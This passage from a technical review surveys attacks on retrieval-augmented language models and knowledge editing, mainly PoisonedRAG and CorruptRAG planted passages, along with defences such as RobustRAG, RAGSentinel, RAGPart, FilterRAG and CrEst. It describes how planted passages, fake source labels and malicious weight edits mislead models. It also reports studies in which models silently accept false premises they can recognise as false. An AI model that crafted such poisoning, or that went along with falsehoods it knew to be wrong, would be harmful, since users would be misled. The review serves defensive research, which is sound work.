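The planted passage must therefore be more than 12 times as far from the honest centre as the two most different honest passages are from each other. Honest passages differ in wording and detail, so they will rarely be close enough together to meet this condition. An operator also can't check the condition without knowing which passages are planted.

Like PRA-RAG, RAGSentinel does better in tests than its theorem suggests. With Mistral-7B and one planted passage in ten, the attack's success rate on Natural Questions fell from 40% to 4%, while accuracy without an attack fell only from 71% to 69%. With Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy without an attack fell further, by 7 points on Natural Questions, 15 on HotpotQA and 14 on MS-MARCO. RAGSentinel roughly doubled the time per question, to about a second.

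With two planted passages in ten, the attack's success rate stayed below 14%. With four or more, false answers became more common than correct ones, even though most passages are still honest at four. Quan and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the method but couldn't query the smaller model. These attackers did slightly better than ordinary PoisonedRAG, with a success rate of up to 11% on HotpotQA. Defending against attackers who can query the smaller model remains an open problem, which matters because the default smaller model is publicly available.

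### Filters that look for signs of tampering

The defences from Pathmanathan and colleagues work earlier, during the search. They look for text that an attacker has added to an irrelevant passage so that the search will return that passage.

RAGPart splits each document into fragments and turns every fragment into a vector. It then averages the vectors in different combinations, runs one search per combination, and keeps the documents that appear most often. Five fragments taken three at a time give ten combinations. If two fragments contain the attacker's text, they appear together in only three of the ten. Pathmanathan and colleagues assume that one poisoned fragment does no harm once averaged with two clean ones. Under that assumption, most searches are unaffected and RAGPart rejects the document. With three poisoned fragments, seven combinations contain at least two of them and the guarantee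 fails.

RAGPart's certificate concerns how the search ranks a document, and the vote is among versions of the same document, so it doesn't compare what different authors say. RAGMask, which has no certificate, hides short stretches of a passage one at a time. If hiding one makes the passage much less similar to the question, RAGMask removes those words and ranks the passage again. RAGMask reduces search accuracy slightly less than RAGPart does but needs more computation.

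Neither method stops a passage that simply states something false. Pathmanathan and colleagues give the example "the capital of France is Berlin". This passage is relevant to a question about France's capital without any added text, and they argue that no defence can recognise it during the search.

FilterRAG, by Edemacu and colleagues, checks passages after the search and offers no certificate. A small language model answers the question from each passage. FilterRAG then counts how often words related to the question or to that answer occur in the passage, and divides by the number of different words in it:

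$$\text{density} = \frac{\text{occurrences of related words}}{\text{number of different words}}.$$

FilterRAG discards passages with a density of 0.2 or more. PoisonedRAG's passages tend to score highly because they are short and repeat the question. In a test with GPT-4o on Natural Questions, where two of the four retrieved passages were planted, FilterRAG reduced the attack's success rate from 86% to 3%. Accuracy was 77%, compared with 83% with no planted passages and no filter. A version that trains a classifier on several such features reached 80% accuracy, but it needs labelled examples of the attack.

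Edemacu and colleagues tested only PoisonedRAG. An attacker could lower a planted passage's density by surrounding the false claim with other material. A short, true announcement might also be dense enough to be discarded.

The table gives PoisonedRAG's success rate, in per cent, with and without each defence. The RobustRAG and RAGSentinel rows come from the same tests. Pathmanathan and colleagues count an attack as successful when the search returns a planted passage, whatever the model then answers, so their results don't belong in the table.

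| Defence and model | Planted passages | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustRAG, Mistral-7B | 1 of 10 | 40 → 11 | 60 → 30 | 34 → 3 |
| RAGSentinel, Mistral-7B | 1 of 10 | 40 → 4 | 60 → 9 | 34 → 5 |
| PRA-RAG, Mistral-7B | 1 of 8 | 46 → 1 | 48 → 3 | 18 → 1 |
| FilterRAG, GPT-4o | 2 of 4 | 86 → 3 | 93 → 9 | 83 → 8 |

### One passage that discredits the others

When a model reads all the passages together, it can give a planted false answer even if most of the passages are honest. Zhang and colleagues' attack, CorruptRAG, plants a single passage among the five retrieved. The planted passage repeats the question and contains a claim that the true answer is an error found in many outdated texts and that the latest data confirm the false one. For a question about the centre of heredity in a cell, the passage labels "nucleus" as outdated and gives "mitochondrion"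 as the correct answer.

The attack worked on 97% of the Natural Questions items with GPT-4o-mini and 89% with GPT-4o. Retrieving 30 passages instead of five didn't help, as success rates stayed similar. Screening the passages for hidden instructions didn't help either. GPT-4o-mini flagged only 10% of the planted passages, which contain claims rather than commands, and wrongly flagged 20% of the honest ones.

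Zhang and colleagues also tried adding correct passages. For each question, they put five texts supporting the true answer into the store and had the search return ten passages. This reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions from 69% to 14%, but CorruptRAG's only from 97% to 80%. The remedy is also hard to apply, because the defender has to know which questions the attacker will target and what the right answers are.

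Answering from each passage separately should weaken the CorruptRAG attack, since a passage that calls the others outdated still gets only one vote. PRA-RAG selects the evidence before the language model reads it, rather than isolating each passage. With one planted passage in eight, CorruptRAG succeeded against PRA-RAG at most 6% of the time across six models and three sets of questions.

### A true correction gets outvoted too

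On the day after the Bundestag elected Friedrich Merz, most stored pages about Germany's chancellor still named Olaf Scholz. Suppose a search returns seven pages naming Scholz, one naming Merz and two that name nobody. Scholz wins the vote, and he would still win if two of his pages changed to Merz. A third change would produce a tie, and a fourth would make Merz the winner.

A rule that only counts how many passages support each answer treats a lie and a correction the same way, so if it withstands two planted pages, it also withstands two true updates. The certificate shows that a few passages can't change the answer, but whether the answer is true depends on the majority being right.

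RAGSentinel and PRA-RAG have a similar problem, because a page naming Merz would probably look like an outlier among pages about Scholz. Their tests don't measure this, since the outlier in those tests is a planted passage. RAGPart doesn't compare what pages claim, so it is less likely to block the correction, but it would also let through a plain lie about the chancellor.

For a new head of government, the delay may last only hours or days, because many news sites report the change at once. A small company's change of director may appear on a single page, while directories keep listing the old name for years. An operator can shorten the delay by refetching stored pages and replacing those that have changed. Refetching doesn't help with archived news reports, which were correct when they appeared and will always name Scholz.

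### Dates and trusted sources

Giving newer pages more weight would let the correction win the vote. If a page's vote loses half its weight every 90 days, seven two-year-old pages naming Scholz have a combined weight of about 0.03, while one new page naming Merz has a weight of 1.

But the attacker's page is new as well. The day before the election, a single planted page naming any other politician would have outvoted all seven pages about Scholz. Without the weighting, the attacker would have needed to replace several of them. Checking dates against the store's own records, rather than the text, stops an attacker from giving a page a false date, but it doesn't solve this problem because the planted page really did arrive that day. CorruptRAG shows that models readily accept a claim to be up to date. Blocking particular words isn't enough, since removing "latest" from the planted text reduced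 its success on Natural Questions only from 97% to 91%.

An operator could limit the damage by favouring new pages only for facts that change, such as who holds an office. A new page claiming that someone else was first on the moon would still have to outvote the old ones. The operator could also require three recent pages from different publishers before accepting a change. The attacker would then need three convincing publishers, but true corrections would also be delayed until three publishers had reported them.

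The other option is to let certain sources override the vote. If the store contains the Bundestag's own report of the election, that page alone could establish Merz as chancellor. An attacker would then gain nothing from adding more wiki pages, and would instead try to break into the parliament's website, imitate its address, or tamper with the store's record of where a page came from. Any of these is harder than editing a wiki, but a single page planted this way would override any number of honest passages.

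Trusted pages also go out of date, so the exception has to account for their dates. Many facts have no official source, and for those the system has to go back to counting pages or weighing each source's credibility.

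## Do models resist false statements when they know better or distrust the source?

Counting passages does not use what the model learned in training or where each passage came from. Either kind of information could expose a planted statement that no other passage contradicts. But the model's own knowledge helps only against falsehoods in the prompt, because after a successful weight edit the false answer comes from the model's own memory. The experiments below therefore apply mainly to in-context edits and poisoned passages.

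### Right when asked, wrong when given a task

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, tested whether models correct false claims that they can recognise as false. They prepared 300 requests that each rest on a false premise, such as a request to describe the features of Tesla's Model S at its launch in 2008. (The car went on sale in 2012.) Each model received the bare request first and then the same request inside an ordinary task with three added parts:

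- some background, such as "I am writing my graduation thesis";
- a format, such as LaTeX or a limit of 50 words;
- an instruction to stick to the task, such as "no disclaimers needed".

DeepSeek-V3.2 pointed out that the date was wrong when it received the request about Tesla on its own, but it wrote a formal paragraph about the car's debut in 2008 when the request was part of a literature review.

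All eight models behaved this way on some premises. Of the premises that a model had corrected in the bare request, it accepted between 19% (Qwen3.5-Plus) and 90% (GPT-5.1) inside a task. Chen and colleagues call this correction suppression. But they count a premise as accepted if the model goes along with it in any of up to ten versions of the task. A separate test used a single combined task and counted acceptances among all 300 premises. The results for five of the models, in per cent, are:

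| Model | Corrected in bare request | Accepted in at least one of ten tasks | Accepted in a single task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3 | 89.6 | 30.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.7 | 84.0 | 60.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0 | 82.9 | 58.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92.0 | 81.2 | 50.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0 | 31.0 | 4.0 |

A rare failure can look common when it is measured over ten attempts. If a model accepts a premise 4% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one acceptance in ten is $1 - 0.96^{10}$, or about 34%, which is close to the 31% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The other four models fail often even in a single task.

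The wording of the instruction matters more than the background story, which on its own raised acceptance by only 0.4 points on average. In a test with a 50-word limit, GPT-5.1 accepted 18% of the premises when the instruction was mild and 61% when it added that there was no need to verify the basics. When the instruction ordered the model to state the claim as fact without caveats, GPT-5.1 accepted 90% and Gemini 3 Flash accepted 97%. An app that secretly adds a false statement to a user's question could add such an order too. A cruder order, which also told the model to ignore its safety guidelines, worked on GPT-5.1 only 38% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that it triggered refusals learned in safety training.

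### Steering a model towards correction

Chen and colleagues argue that the model registers the error but doesn't act on it. They compared Qwen3.5-9B's hidden states on 134 false premises that it corrected in the bare request but accepted in a task. The hidden states for the words of the false claim were almost identical in both cases (cosine similarity above 0.99), and the model gave those words about the same probability. This is weak evidence, because the words are the same in both prompts and the comparison includes no true claims. The hidden states could match just as closely if the model had registered no error in either case. The model's corrections in the bare request are better evidence that it had the knowledge.

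A clearer difference appears at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts to answer. There, the hidden states for corrected and accepted premises separate in the middle layers. One of the two remedies in the paper exploits this. It averages the difference between the two hidden states over many pairs of prompts,

$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{\text{bare}} - h_i^{\text{task}}\right),$$

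and then adds a multiple of this direction whenever the model generates a token:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\frac{d}{\|d\|}.$$

$\alpha$ sets the strength of the steering. With steering, Qwen3.5-9B corrected 58% of the 134 false premises, compared with 20.5% when it was prompted to check facts, but its score on a sample of 233 exam questions fell from 78% to 61%. The other remedy uses changes in attention between early and late layers to locate the false claim, then strengthens that claim's influence on the answer. It corrected 33% of the premises without lowering the exam score.

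Llama 3.1 8B gained less from the two remedies. Chen and colleagues had selected these premises because Qwen failed on them, but Llama already corrected 40% without either remedy. The remedies raised this to 54% and 50%, respectively. Telling Llama to check facts made almost no difference.

All 134 premises are false, so a model that objected to every request would score 100%. The test therefore can't show whether steering would also make an outdated model reject true updates, such as the news that Friedrich Merz is Germany's chancellor.

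### Objections that readers miss

People also repeat false claims while asking for something else. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) measures how often models object when this happens. The researchers turned wrong answers from a translated multiple-choice exam into 2,685 false statements in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. They put each statement into three kinds of prompt. In one, the user asks whether the statement is true; in another, a student preparing for an exam asks for search terms about it; and in the last, a professor asks for academic papers about it.

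Gemini 3.5 Flash then labelled the phrases in the replies of seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Pushback could be explicit ("is false") or indirect ("is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification"). The pushback gap is the difference between two rates:

$$\text{gap} = P(\text{pushback} \mid \text{asked to verify}) - P(\text{pushback} \mid \text{asked for search terms or papers}).$$

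The gap was small for the two Qwen 3.5 models and larger for the others. Across all models and languages, 65.3% of the replies to students and professors contained some pushback. The true rate of useful replies may be somewhat higher, because the labels cover only phrases that comment on the user's statement. A reply that gave the right fact without mentioning the error would not count.

Some prompts also gave the student's source for the statement. Models pushed back less when the student cited a textbook than when the student cited a friend. This would be sensible if the models could check the textbook, but the prompt contained only the words "as shown in my textbook", which an attacker can add to any false statement.

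Even when a model objects, the user may not notice. Of all replies to students and professors, 29.4% mixed pushback with praise or confirmation, usually with the approval first. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figure was 60.1%. The replies averaged about 47 lines, of which only two or three contained any pushback.

The researchers tested what readers take from such replies by asking 300 people to pick the best search terms from five replies each. Before and after reading a reply, participants also rated the accuracy of the student's statement, which was always false. Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably lowered the ratings. English speakers rated the statement as inaccurate 28.7% of the time after indirect pushback and only 46.7% of the time after explicit refutation.

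Chinese speakers' ratings, by contrast, shifted significantly only after replies that approved first and then objected indirectly. The difference may not come from the speakers themselves, because the replies differed between languages and each group was small, with 100 people per language split across four kinds of reply.

A simple remedy is to start the model's reply with "Wait a minute" and let the model continue. This increased pushback, and closed the gap completely for some models in English, but it also made models object to some true statements. These false alarms matter for a service that adds recent facts to its prompts, because an outdated model is likely to dispute new facts.

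### Choosing between memory and context

Some methods change how strongly a model relies on its prompt. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) presents one that can increase or decrease that reliance by acting on attention heads, the parts of each attention layer that separately weight information from earlier tokens.

Earlier work had sorted attention heads into "memory heads" and "context heads" and switched off whichever group was unwanted. Li and colleagues found that the same head can favour the remembered answer with one prompt and the prompt's answer with another. Using prompts with a single false sentence, they identified the four heads in Gemma-2b whose removal most increased the probability of the prompt's answer. When a persuasive paragraph supported the falsehood, switching off two of those four made that answer less probable instead. Changing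 more heads at once can also weaken the effect. Changing the best head raised the probability of the remembered answer from 3% to 12%, and changing the best three raised it to 24%, but changing the best ten raised it only to 14%.

Their method, Just Run Twice (JuICE), deals with both problems:

1. Decide whether the model should favour its memory or the prompt.
2. Scale each head up or down on four sample questions, and measure how this changes the probability of the desired answer.
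3. Keep only heads that never hurt, whether the prompt contains no falsehood, one false sentence or a persuasive paragraph. Then take the best few, for example five.
4. For a new question, run the model once and save the outputs of those heads.
5. Run it again, adding scaled copies of the saved outputs.

The saved outputs come from an undisturbed run. If the method changed several heads in one run, changes in early layers would alter what later heads do.

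The table shows average accuracy before and after, in per cent. In the first three rows, which cover six kinds of fact such as capitals and book authors, the desired answer is the true one the model learned. In the last row, it is the one the prompt calls for.

| Desired source and kind of prompt | Gemma-2b | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Memory, no false statement | 78.1 → 79.1 | 82.5 → 82.2 |
| Memory, one false sentence | 11.3 → 75.3 | 25.9 → 82.5 |
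| Memory, persuasive false paragraph | 0.2 → 73.4 | 0.2 → 83.0 |
| Prompt, five other tests | 45.0 → 66.2 | 34.9 → 66.6 |

A persuasive paragraph almost always misled these models, and JuICE almost completely reversed this effect. Telling Gemma-2b to answer from memory worked far less often, in 29.6% of cases after one false sentence and 10.5% after a paragraph. These are small, old models without chat training, so the results may not apply to current assistants.

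JuICE is limited because it doesn't determine which source is right. Li and colleagues decided that before each test, and JuICE then favoured the source they had chosen. They treated the prompt as misleading in the first three rows of the table and as the target in the last.

Their mathematical analysis makes the same point. They study a two-layer transformer that has learned both to recall facts and to copy from its prompt. It gives the remembered answer if

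$$e^{C_1} C_3 < e^{C_2} C_4$$

and the prompt's answer otherwise. Here $C_1$ and $C_2$ measure how strongly the model attends to the word to be copied and to the subject of the fact. $C_3$ and $C_4$ measure how strongly it then produces the copied word and the remembered fact. Training sets all four numbers, partly through how often each kind of example appears. None of them depends on whether the statement in the prompt is true.

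Suppose a service adds a statement to each of 1,000 questions, and every statement contradicts what the model learned. Of these, 950 are true updates and 50 are malicious edits. Making the model always answer from memory blocks all 50 attacks but also discards all 950 updates. Making it always follow the prompt gives the right answer 95% of the time but lets every attack through. The operator could do better by choosing separately for each question, but would then need to know which statements were false, and with that knowledge could delete them from the prompt.

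For a model with a malicious weight edit, the safe setting is instead to favour the supplied text over memory. The model's memory contains the planted answer, so a push towards memory would favour the falsehood over a true passage that contradicts it.

### Which sources models favour

When a model can't check a statement against its own knowledge, it might still judge the statement by its source. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested whether models consider the source when two passages disagree. The study used 7,440 pairs of tables about invented people, places and organisations. The tables in each pair differ in one detail, such as a person's nationality, and both versions are equally plausible. Because the subjects are invented, models can't have learned the answers in training.

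The sources are invented too. A table might come from a government registry in a fictional town, a made-up newspaper, a person with a common American name or a social media account such as "@GrantedMortal7505". Each model had to pick answer A or B. Schuster and colleagues compared its probability for A with and without the source labels:

$$\text{SP} = P(A \mid \text{tables with sources}) - P(A \mid \text{tables without sources}).$$

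A positive value means that the labels moved the model towards A. Averaging over both orders of the tables removes the effect of position.

All 13 open-weight models, from 3 to 72 billion parameters, favoured a table with a named source over one without. Eleven favoured both government agencies and newspapers over individuals and social media accounts. Overall, the models favoured government agencies most, followed by newspapers. They also favoured newspapers with a larger stated circulation and social media accounts with more followers.

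This ranking broke down as soon as a claim appeared twice. Schuster and colleagues set one table from a government source against a conflicting claim from social media, and varied how the social media claim appeared:

| Form of the social media claim | Average change in preference (points) |
|---|---|
| Two copies of the table, from two accounts | 33.9 |
| Two copies of the table, from the same account | 30.0 |
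| One table that names two accounts | 6.2 |

When the social media claim appeared twice, every model switched to it, even if both copies came from the same account. The models kept the government's claim when the social media claim appeared in a single table that named two accounts. Repeating the text therefore influenced the models much more than adding a second supporter. This helps explain why planting several passages is effective when a model reads them all together.

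Telling the models to weigh credibility and disregard repetition helped, but in most cases it didn't restore the original ranking. Training worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B so that its answers to prompts with a repeated table matched the answers the original model gave when the table appeared only once. This training, combined with an instruction to consider credibility, cut the effect of repeating a social media claim from 33.2 points to 7.2. An operator can also delete exact copies before the model reads them, but an attacker can evade a simple search for duplicates by rewording each passage.

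The experiment allowed only single-letter answers, so a model that writes out its reasoning first might handle the conflict differently.

### Telling a model to ignore bad sources

*The SMeL Test* (Synthetic Media Literacy; Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) included models that reason before they answer. The paper cites a well-known failure of Google's AI Overviews, which advised users to add glue to pizza, apparently because the system treated a Reddit joke as serious advice.

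For the test, GPT-4o wrote documents about fictional government agencies, crimes and natural disasters. It imitated seven kinds of source, from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the *New York Times* down to the forum 4chan, a fan fiction site and rambling texts with no named author. Each document carries a matching web address, apart from those of unknown origin. The models read them among irrelevant web pages, with a warning to disregard untrustworthy sources, and had to do three things:

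- answer a question when only an untrustworthy document contains an answer, where the right response is "I don't know";
- answer a question when a good and a bad source disagree, for example about whether an agency's budget is $11 billion or $9.5 billion;
- write a factual summary without using anything from the bad source.

The models did worst when the question came with a single, untrustworthy source. Every model gave that source's answer more than 35% of the time, and most did so almost always. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best. The models were much better at choosing between two sources, and reasoning models such as o3 and o3-mini did better than the others. Larger models in the Gemma and Llama families did not clearly beat smaller ones.

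When Ahdritz and Kleiman asked the models directly which sources were better, the models answered correctly. As with false premises, a correct judgement on request did not guarantee that a model would apply it during a task. The instruction to ignore bad sources failed most often when a bad source was the only one that answered the question. This is a problem for defenders because a poisoned passage about an obscure subject may well be the only passage that does.

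The fan fiction and encyclopedia documents differ in style as well as in address, so Ahdritz and Kleiman ran a second test with 413 pairs of real news articles. Each pair had one article from Reuters and one from an unreliable site, with contradictory details inserted, such as the colour of someone's shirt. The models generally did worse, perhaps because both articles read like news. This test is closer to a real attack, since an attacker can imitate the style of a news report. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

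### Estimating credibility from agreement

A system could also calculate how credible each passage is and tell the model. Adila, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CrEst*, do this without any information about authors. They assume that an ideal true document exists and that credible passages lie close to it in meaning. An embedding model turns each passage $i$ into a vector $\lambda_i$. If $\lambda^*$ is the vector of the unknown true document, the passage's expected error and credibility are

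$$e_i = \mathbb{E}\,\|\lambda_i - \lambda^*\|^2, \qquad s_i = \frac{1}{e_i}.$$

Nobody knows $\lambda^*$, but the distances between passages can stand in for it. Let $\delta_{ij}$ be the expected squared distance between passages $i$ and $j$. If their errors are unrelated, then $\delta_{ij} = e_i + e_j$. Three passages give three such equations, and solving them yields

$$e_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\delta_{ij} + \delta_{ik} - \delta_{jk}\right).$$

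Suppose two honest passages, A and B, have a squared distance of 2 between them, and a planted passage, C, has a squared distance of 10 from each. The estimated error is then $\tfrac{1}{2}(2 + 10 - 10) = 1$ for A and B, and $\tfrac{1}{2}(10 + 10 - 2) = 9$ for C. A and B each get a credibility of 1, and C gets 0.11.

CrEst can pass these scores to the model as words such as "low" or "high" credibility, or use them to scale the attention each passage receives. It uses several embedding models to reduce noise. With Mistral-7B, adding the words to the prompt raised accuracy from 59.7% to 64.3% on Natural Questions and from 43.0% to 50.0% on HotpotQA. With Gemma 7B, it raised accuracy from 42.7% to 73.8% on Natural Questions but lowered it from 26.6% to 22.6% on HotpotQA.

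Adila and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail when more than half of the passages are unreliable. They consider this rare, which may be true of ordinary searches but not when an attacker has targeted the question. If B and C are both planted and A is honest, the same distances give the planted passages a credibility of 1 and the honest one 0.11.

The method can also fail when most passages are honest. The equation $\delta_{ij} = e_i + e_j$ holds only if the errors are unrelated, and passages that an attacker wrote to support the same lie share an error. In general,

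$$\delta_{ij} = e_i + e_j - 2c_{ij},$$

where $c_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\left[(\lambda_i - \lambda^*)\cdot(\lambda_j - \lambda^*)\right]$ measures how far the two errors point the same way. A shared error brings the passages closer together, and the formula mistakes this for accuracy.

Suppose a search returns three honest passages and two identical planted ones, and the squared distance between any two different texts is 10. Averaging the formula over all groups of three gives each planted passage an error of 2.5 and each honest one an error of 5.8, so the two copies look more than twice as credible as the honest majority. This can easily happen when three honest authors describe the same event in their own words.

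Embeddings also capture the topic of a passage more than the detail in dispute. A page that names Scholz as chancellor and an otherwise matching page that names Merz may have almost the same vector. When the distances reflect the disagreement, a single page with a true correction gets the low score.

### Who writes the label?

A trust score can't rely on a passage's description of itself or on its source label. The agencies and newspapers in Schuster and colleagues' experiment didn't exist, so they had no track record, but their names alone influenced the models. An attacker can exploit this by starting a planted passage with "Official report of the Bundestag", and a user can cite a textbook in a prompt for a claim the textbook doesn't contain.

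The system therefore has to supply the label from its own record of each page, which can differ from what the text claims (the entries are invented):

| Passage | What the text claims | What the system recorded |
|---|---|---|
| "The chancellor is [losing candidate]" | Official report of the Bundestag | Public wiki, changed yesterday by a new account |
| "The Bundestag elected Friedrich Merz" | Official report of the Bundestag | The parliament's own website, 6 May 2025 |

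Only the right-hand column should affect the passage's weight. If a wiki page quotes the Bundestag, the passage's label should name the wiki until the system has fetched the original report. The records also need protection, for example through authenticated provenance.

A planted passage can also fake a source label. If the system marks each source with a line that begins "Source:", the passage can include such a line halfway through, so that its second half looks like a separate document from the parliament. The system therefore has to remove or alter any text in a passage that imitates its markers.

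Models don't always use a source label, even when it is correct. In the SMeL Test, each document's address matched the kind of source it imitated, but models still copied answers from fan fiction. An operator can avoid depending on the model by having a program remove every passage from ruled-out sources before the model reads anything, so that it can't repeat them.

Labelling passages with their source works when the operator's own system fetched them. When an app sends a finished prompt, the operator can't tell where the facts in it came from, so it can truthfully label them only with the app's name. If the app planted the false statement, the attacker also wrote any more specific source given in the prompt.

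## Can a true correction be told from a false insertion?

An operator who discovers an edit still has to decide whether to keep it. Detection alone isn't enough to decide, because a good detector flags true corrections as well as false insertions. In May 2026, Holmov and colleagues reviewed countermeasures to malicious editing. They listed work on detecting, reversing and tracing edits, but none of it shows how to tell whether an edit is true.

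### Sorting edits by type

In *Identifying Knowledge Editing Types in Large Language Models*, Li and colleagues tried to go further. They argue that knowing only that someone edited an answer doesn't tell users whether to trust it, or developers what the editor intended. Their task, Knowledge Editing Type Identification (KETI), is to decide whether a model's answer comes from an edit and, if so, from which type. The benchmark has 1,432 samples:

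| Type | Samples | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 307 | It is fine to cheat on taxes |
| Behavioural misleading | 307 | Advice to burn down a building because the neighbours are noisy |
| Bias | 178 | Only gay people may wear pink |
| Offensiveness | 144 | An insult in reply to a question about rectangles |
| Fact update | 221 | Cadwalader Evans sat in the Pennsylvania House of Representatives |
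| Unedited | 275 | A question about raw honey, with no edit |

Li and colleagues applied all the edits to four models with each of three editors: GRACE; FT-M, which fine-tunes one layer; and UnKE, which is built for free-form text. They kept failed edits in the test because a real attacker's edits may fail too. They trained eight classifiers on 70% of the samples and tested them on the rest.

Five of the classifiers use the model's last-layer hidden state at the end of the question. The other three simulate the case where a customer sees only the model's output. They encode the question and answer with BERT, and two of them also use the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

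The average F1 score was 0.745 across a reported 92 experiments (eight classifiers, three editors and four models would make 96). Guessing among the six labels would score below 0.2. The best score, 0.861, came from a BERT classifier using token probabilities from Llama 3.1 8B edited with FT-M. Reworded questions gave about the same average, 0.753. Li and colleagues conclude that identifying malicious edits is feasible, but that an error rate of about 25% is still a serious risk.

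### Topic or falsehood?

In one setting, a classifier that reads only the question and the answer scored 0.771, compared with 0.861 for the best classifier. On Qwen2.5 after FT-M edits, it scored 0.821 and beat all seven others. Most of the information therefore seems to come from the text. For example, advice to burn down a building is easy to recognise as harmful without examining the model that produced it.

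The two types of edit also come from different datasets. The harmful edits come from AdvBench, a collection of harmful strings, and EditAttack, while the fact updates come from zsRE. Li and colleagues chose zsRE answers of more than 50 characters so that length would not distinguish the two types, but they didn't match the subjects or the style. A classifier can therefore learn to tell tax advice from a legislator's biography without any information about whether either is true.

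This may explain why fact updates were the easiest type to identify. Li and colleagues print nine errors, none involving a fact update, and the confusion they describe as frequent is between bias and behavioural misleading. They suggest that fact updates stand out because they often name people, places or organisations. But a false claim that Cadwalader Evans held a different office would name them too. The benchmark doesn't pair true and false answers to the same question, so its scores can't show whether a classifier would detect such a falsehood.

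Failed edits raise a further doubt. After UnKE edited GPT2-XL, the model gave the new answer to 1.4% of the questions, exactly as often as before, yet a logistic regression classifier still reached an F1 score of 0.809. Li and colleagues take such results as a sign that failed edits leave traces of the editor's intentions, but the classifier may instead have learned which kinds of question go with which type of edit.

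Human ratings provide some support for that explanation. Two people judged samples of 20 predictions that the classifier had got right, with a score of 20 meaning full agreement. They gave 17.5 for FT-M edits to GPT2-XL but only 6 for UnKE edits, which had failed, so they saw little evidence of an edit in those cases.

Li and colleagues also ran their two best classifiers on unedited models, which helps to separate the two explanations. A classifier that responds to traces of editing should label every answer "unedited". One that recognises the question should sort the answers as before and label about 19% of them "unedited", the share of unedited questions in the benchmark.

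The published F1 scores for this test range from 0.005 to 0.331, but they appear to be averages over up to six labels, only one of which can be right. Undoing the averaging gives the share of answers that each classifier correctly labelled "unedited". That share was between 10% and 30% in 17 of the 24 combinations of classifier, editor and model, and above half in only three.

The classifier trained on FT-M edits to Llama 3.1 has the best overall score and the highest share, about 99%. It does seem to respond to editing. But when Li and colleagues tested it on GRACE edits to the same model, its F1 score fell to 0.075, so it had probably learned something specific to FT-M.

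Other classifiers performed better when the editor changed, in what the paper calls a "cross-domain" test. In 111 of 144 comparisons, they kept more than 60% of their original performance. However, the questions still came from the same datasets, so a classifier that relied on topic would also pass. A proper test would mix true and false answers about the same subjects, but nobody appears to have run one.

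These classifiers could still be useful as content filters. An insult or dangerous advice is harmful whether or not it contains a false statement, and its wording is good evidence of the harm. Misinformation is different because its harm depends on its being false.

### The same weights on two days

*Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?* (Chen et al.) concludes the opposite, that harmful edits are hard to distinguish from benign ones, because both kinds barely change general benchmark scores. With ROME, Llama3-8b's average BoolQ score was 59.9% after edits that corrected its own errors and 61.1% after edits that planted misinformation, a gap smaller than the variation between individual corrections. But these benchmarks can't detect a change to a single fact, so they can't show whether the change is true.

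A stronger argument leads to the same conclusion. Suppose that on 5 May 2025 someone uses ROME to make a model name Friedrich Merz as Germany's chancellor, which is false at the time. On 6 May, the Bundestag elects Merz, and the edit becomes true without any change to the weights.

Let $\theta_e$ be the edited weights and $T$ any test that takes them and returns "true" or "false". $T$ may use hidden states, probabilities or the answers to a million questions, because the model computes all of these from $\theta_e$ and from prompts that the tester can fix in advance. If $y(d)$ is the correct verdict on day $d$, then

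$$T(\theta_e)\ \text{is the same on both days, but}\ y(\text{5 May}) \ne y(\text{6 May}).$$

So $T$ is wrong on one of the two days. More training data or a better classifier wouldn't help, because the test's input is the same on both days. The argument also applies to an in-context edit, where the prompt, including the inserted sentence, is the same on both days.

Adding a date to the question, as in "Who is chancellor on 6 May 2025?", gives it a fixed answer, but a model trained before the election still can't know that answer. The tester needs a report of the vote from outside the model.

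The argument rules out only a test that is always right, so a test could still be right often. If most edits that name a new head of government are genuine, a test that accepts all of them will usually be correct. A classifier can learn finer patterns of the same kind, such as which subjects attackers tend to lie about, so a high average score on a benchmark doesn't contradict the argument. But these patterns protect least against an attacker who words a lie to look like an ordinary correction.

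The argument also depends on a claim whose truth changed while the model stayed the same. Many lies concern facts that don't change, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, and a model may encode a lot of information that contradicts the lie.

### Does the new fact fit its neighbours?

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, measure how well a fact fits with related facts in a model. They started with 995 questions that a Qwen3 model answered correctly in all 30 attempts. After they added misleading context, accuracy fell to 33.8%. In one example, the model correctly named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but switched to Jacob Palis when other speakers in the prompt agreed on Palis.

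Xu and colleagues argue that a fact is more secure if the model also knows its neighbours, such as facts about Viana's career. Their neighbour-consistency belief (NCB) score combines the two:

$$S_{\text{NCB}} = p_* \left(\prod_{i=1}^{m} p_i\right)^{1/m}$$

- $p_*$ is the share of attempts in which the model answers the main question correctly.
- $p_i$ is the same share for neighbouring question $i$, and $m$ is the number of such questions.
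- The exponent $1/m$ makes the second factor a geometric mean, so that facts with many neighbours don't score lower just for that reason.

Suppose a model always answers the main question correctly and gets four neighbouring questions right in 100%, 90%, 80% and 90% of attempts. The score is about 0.90. If the last figure drops to 10%, the score falls to about 0.52. If the model never gets one of the neighbouring questions right, the score is zero.

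The main experiment used 2,000 facts with an average of nearly eight neighbours each. Xu and colleagues took the facts that each model answered perfectly, ranked them by NCB score, and then applied pressure. Other speakers in the prompt gave or hinted at a wrong answer, or a source such as a blog or an academic paper did. The table shows how much accuracy fell under pressure from other speakers, in per cent:

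| Model | Lowest-scoring 35% of facts | Highest-scoring 35% of facts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 25.7 | 16.0 |
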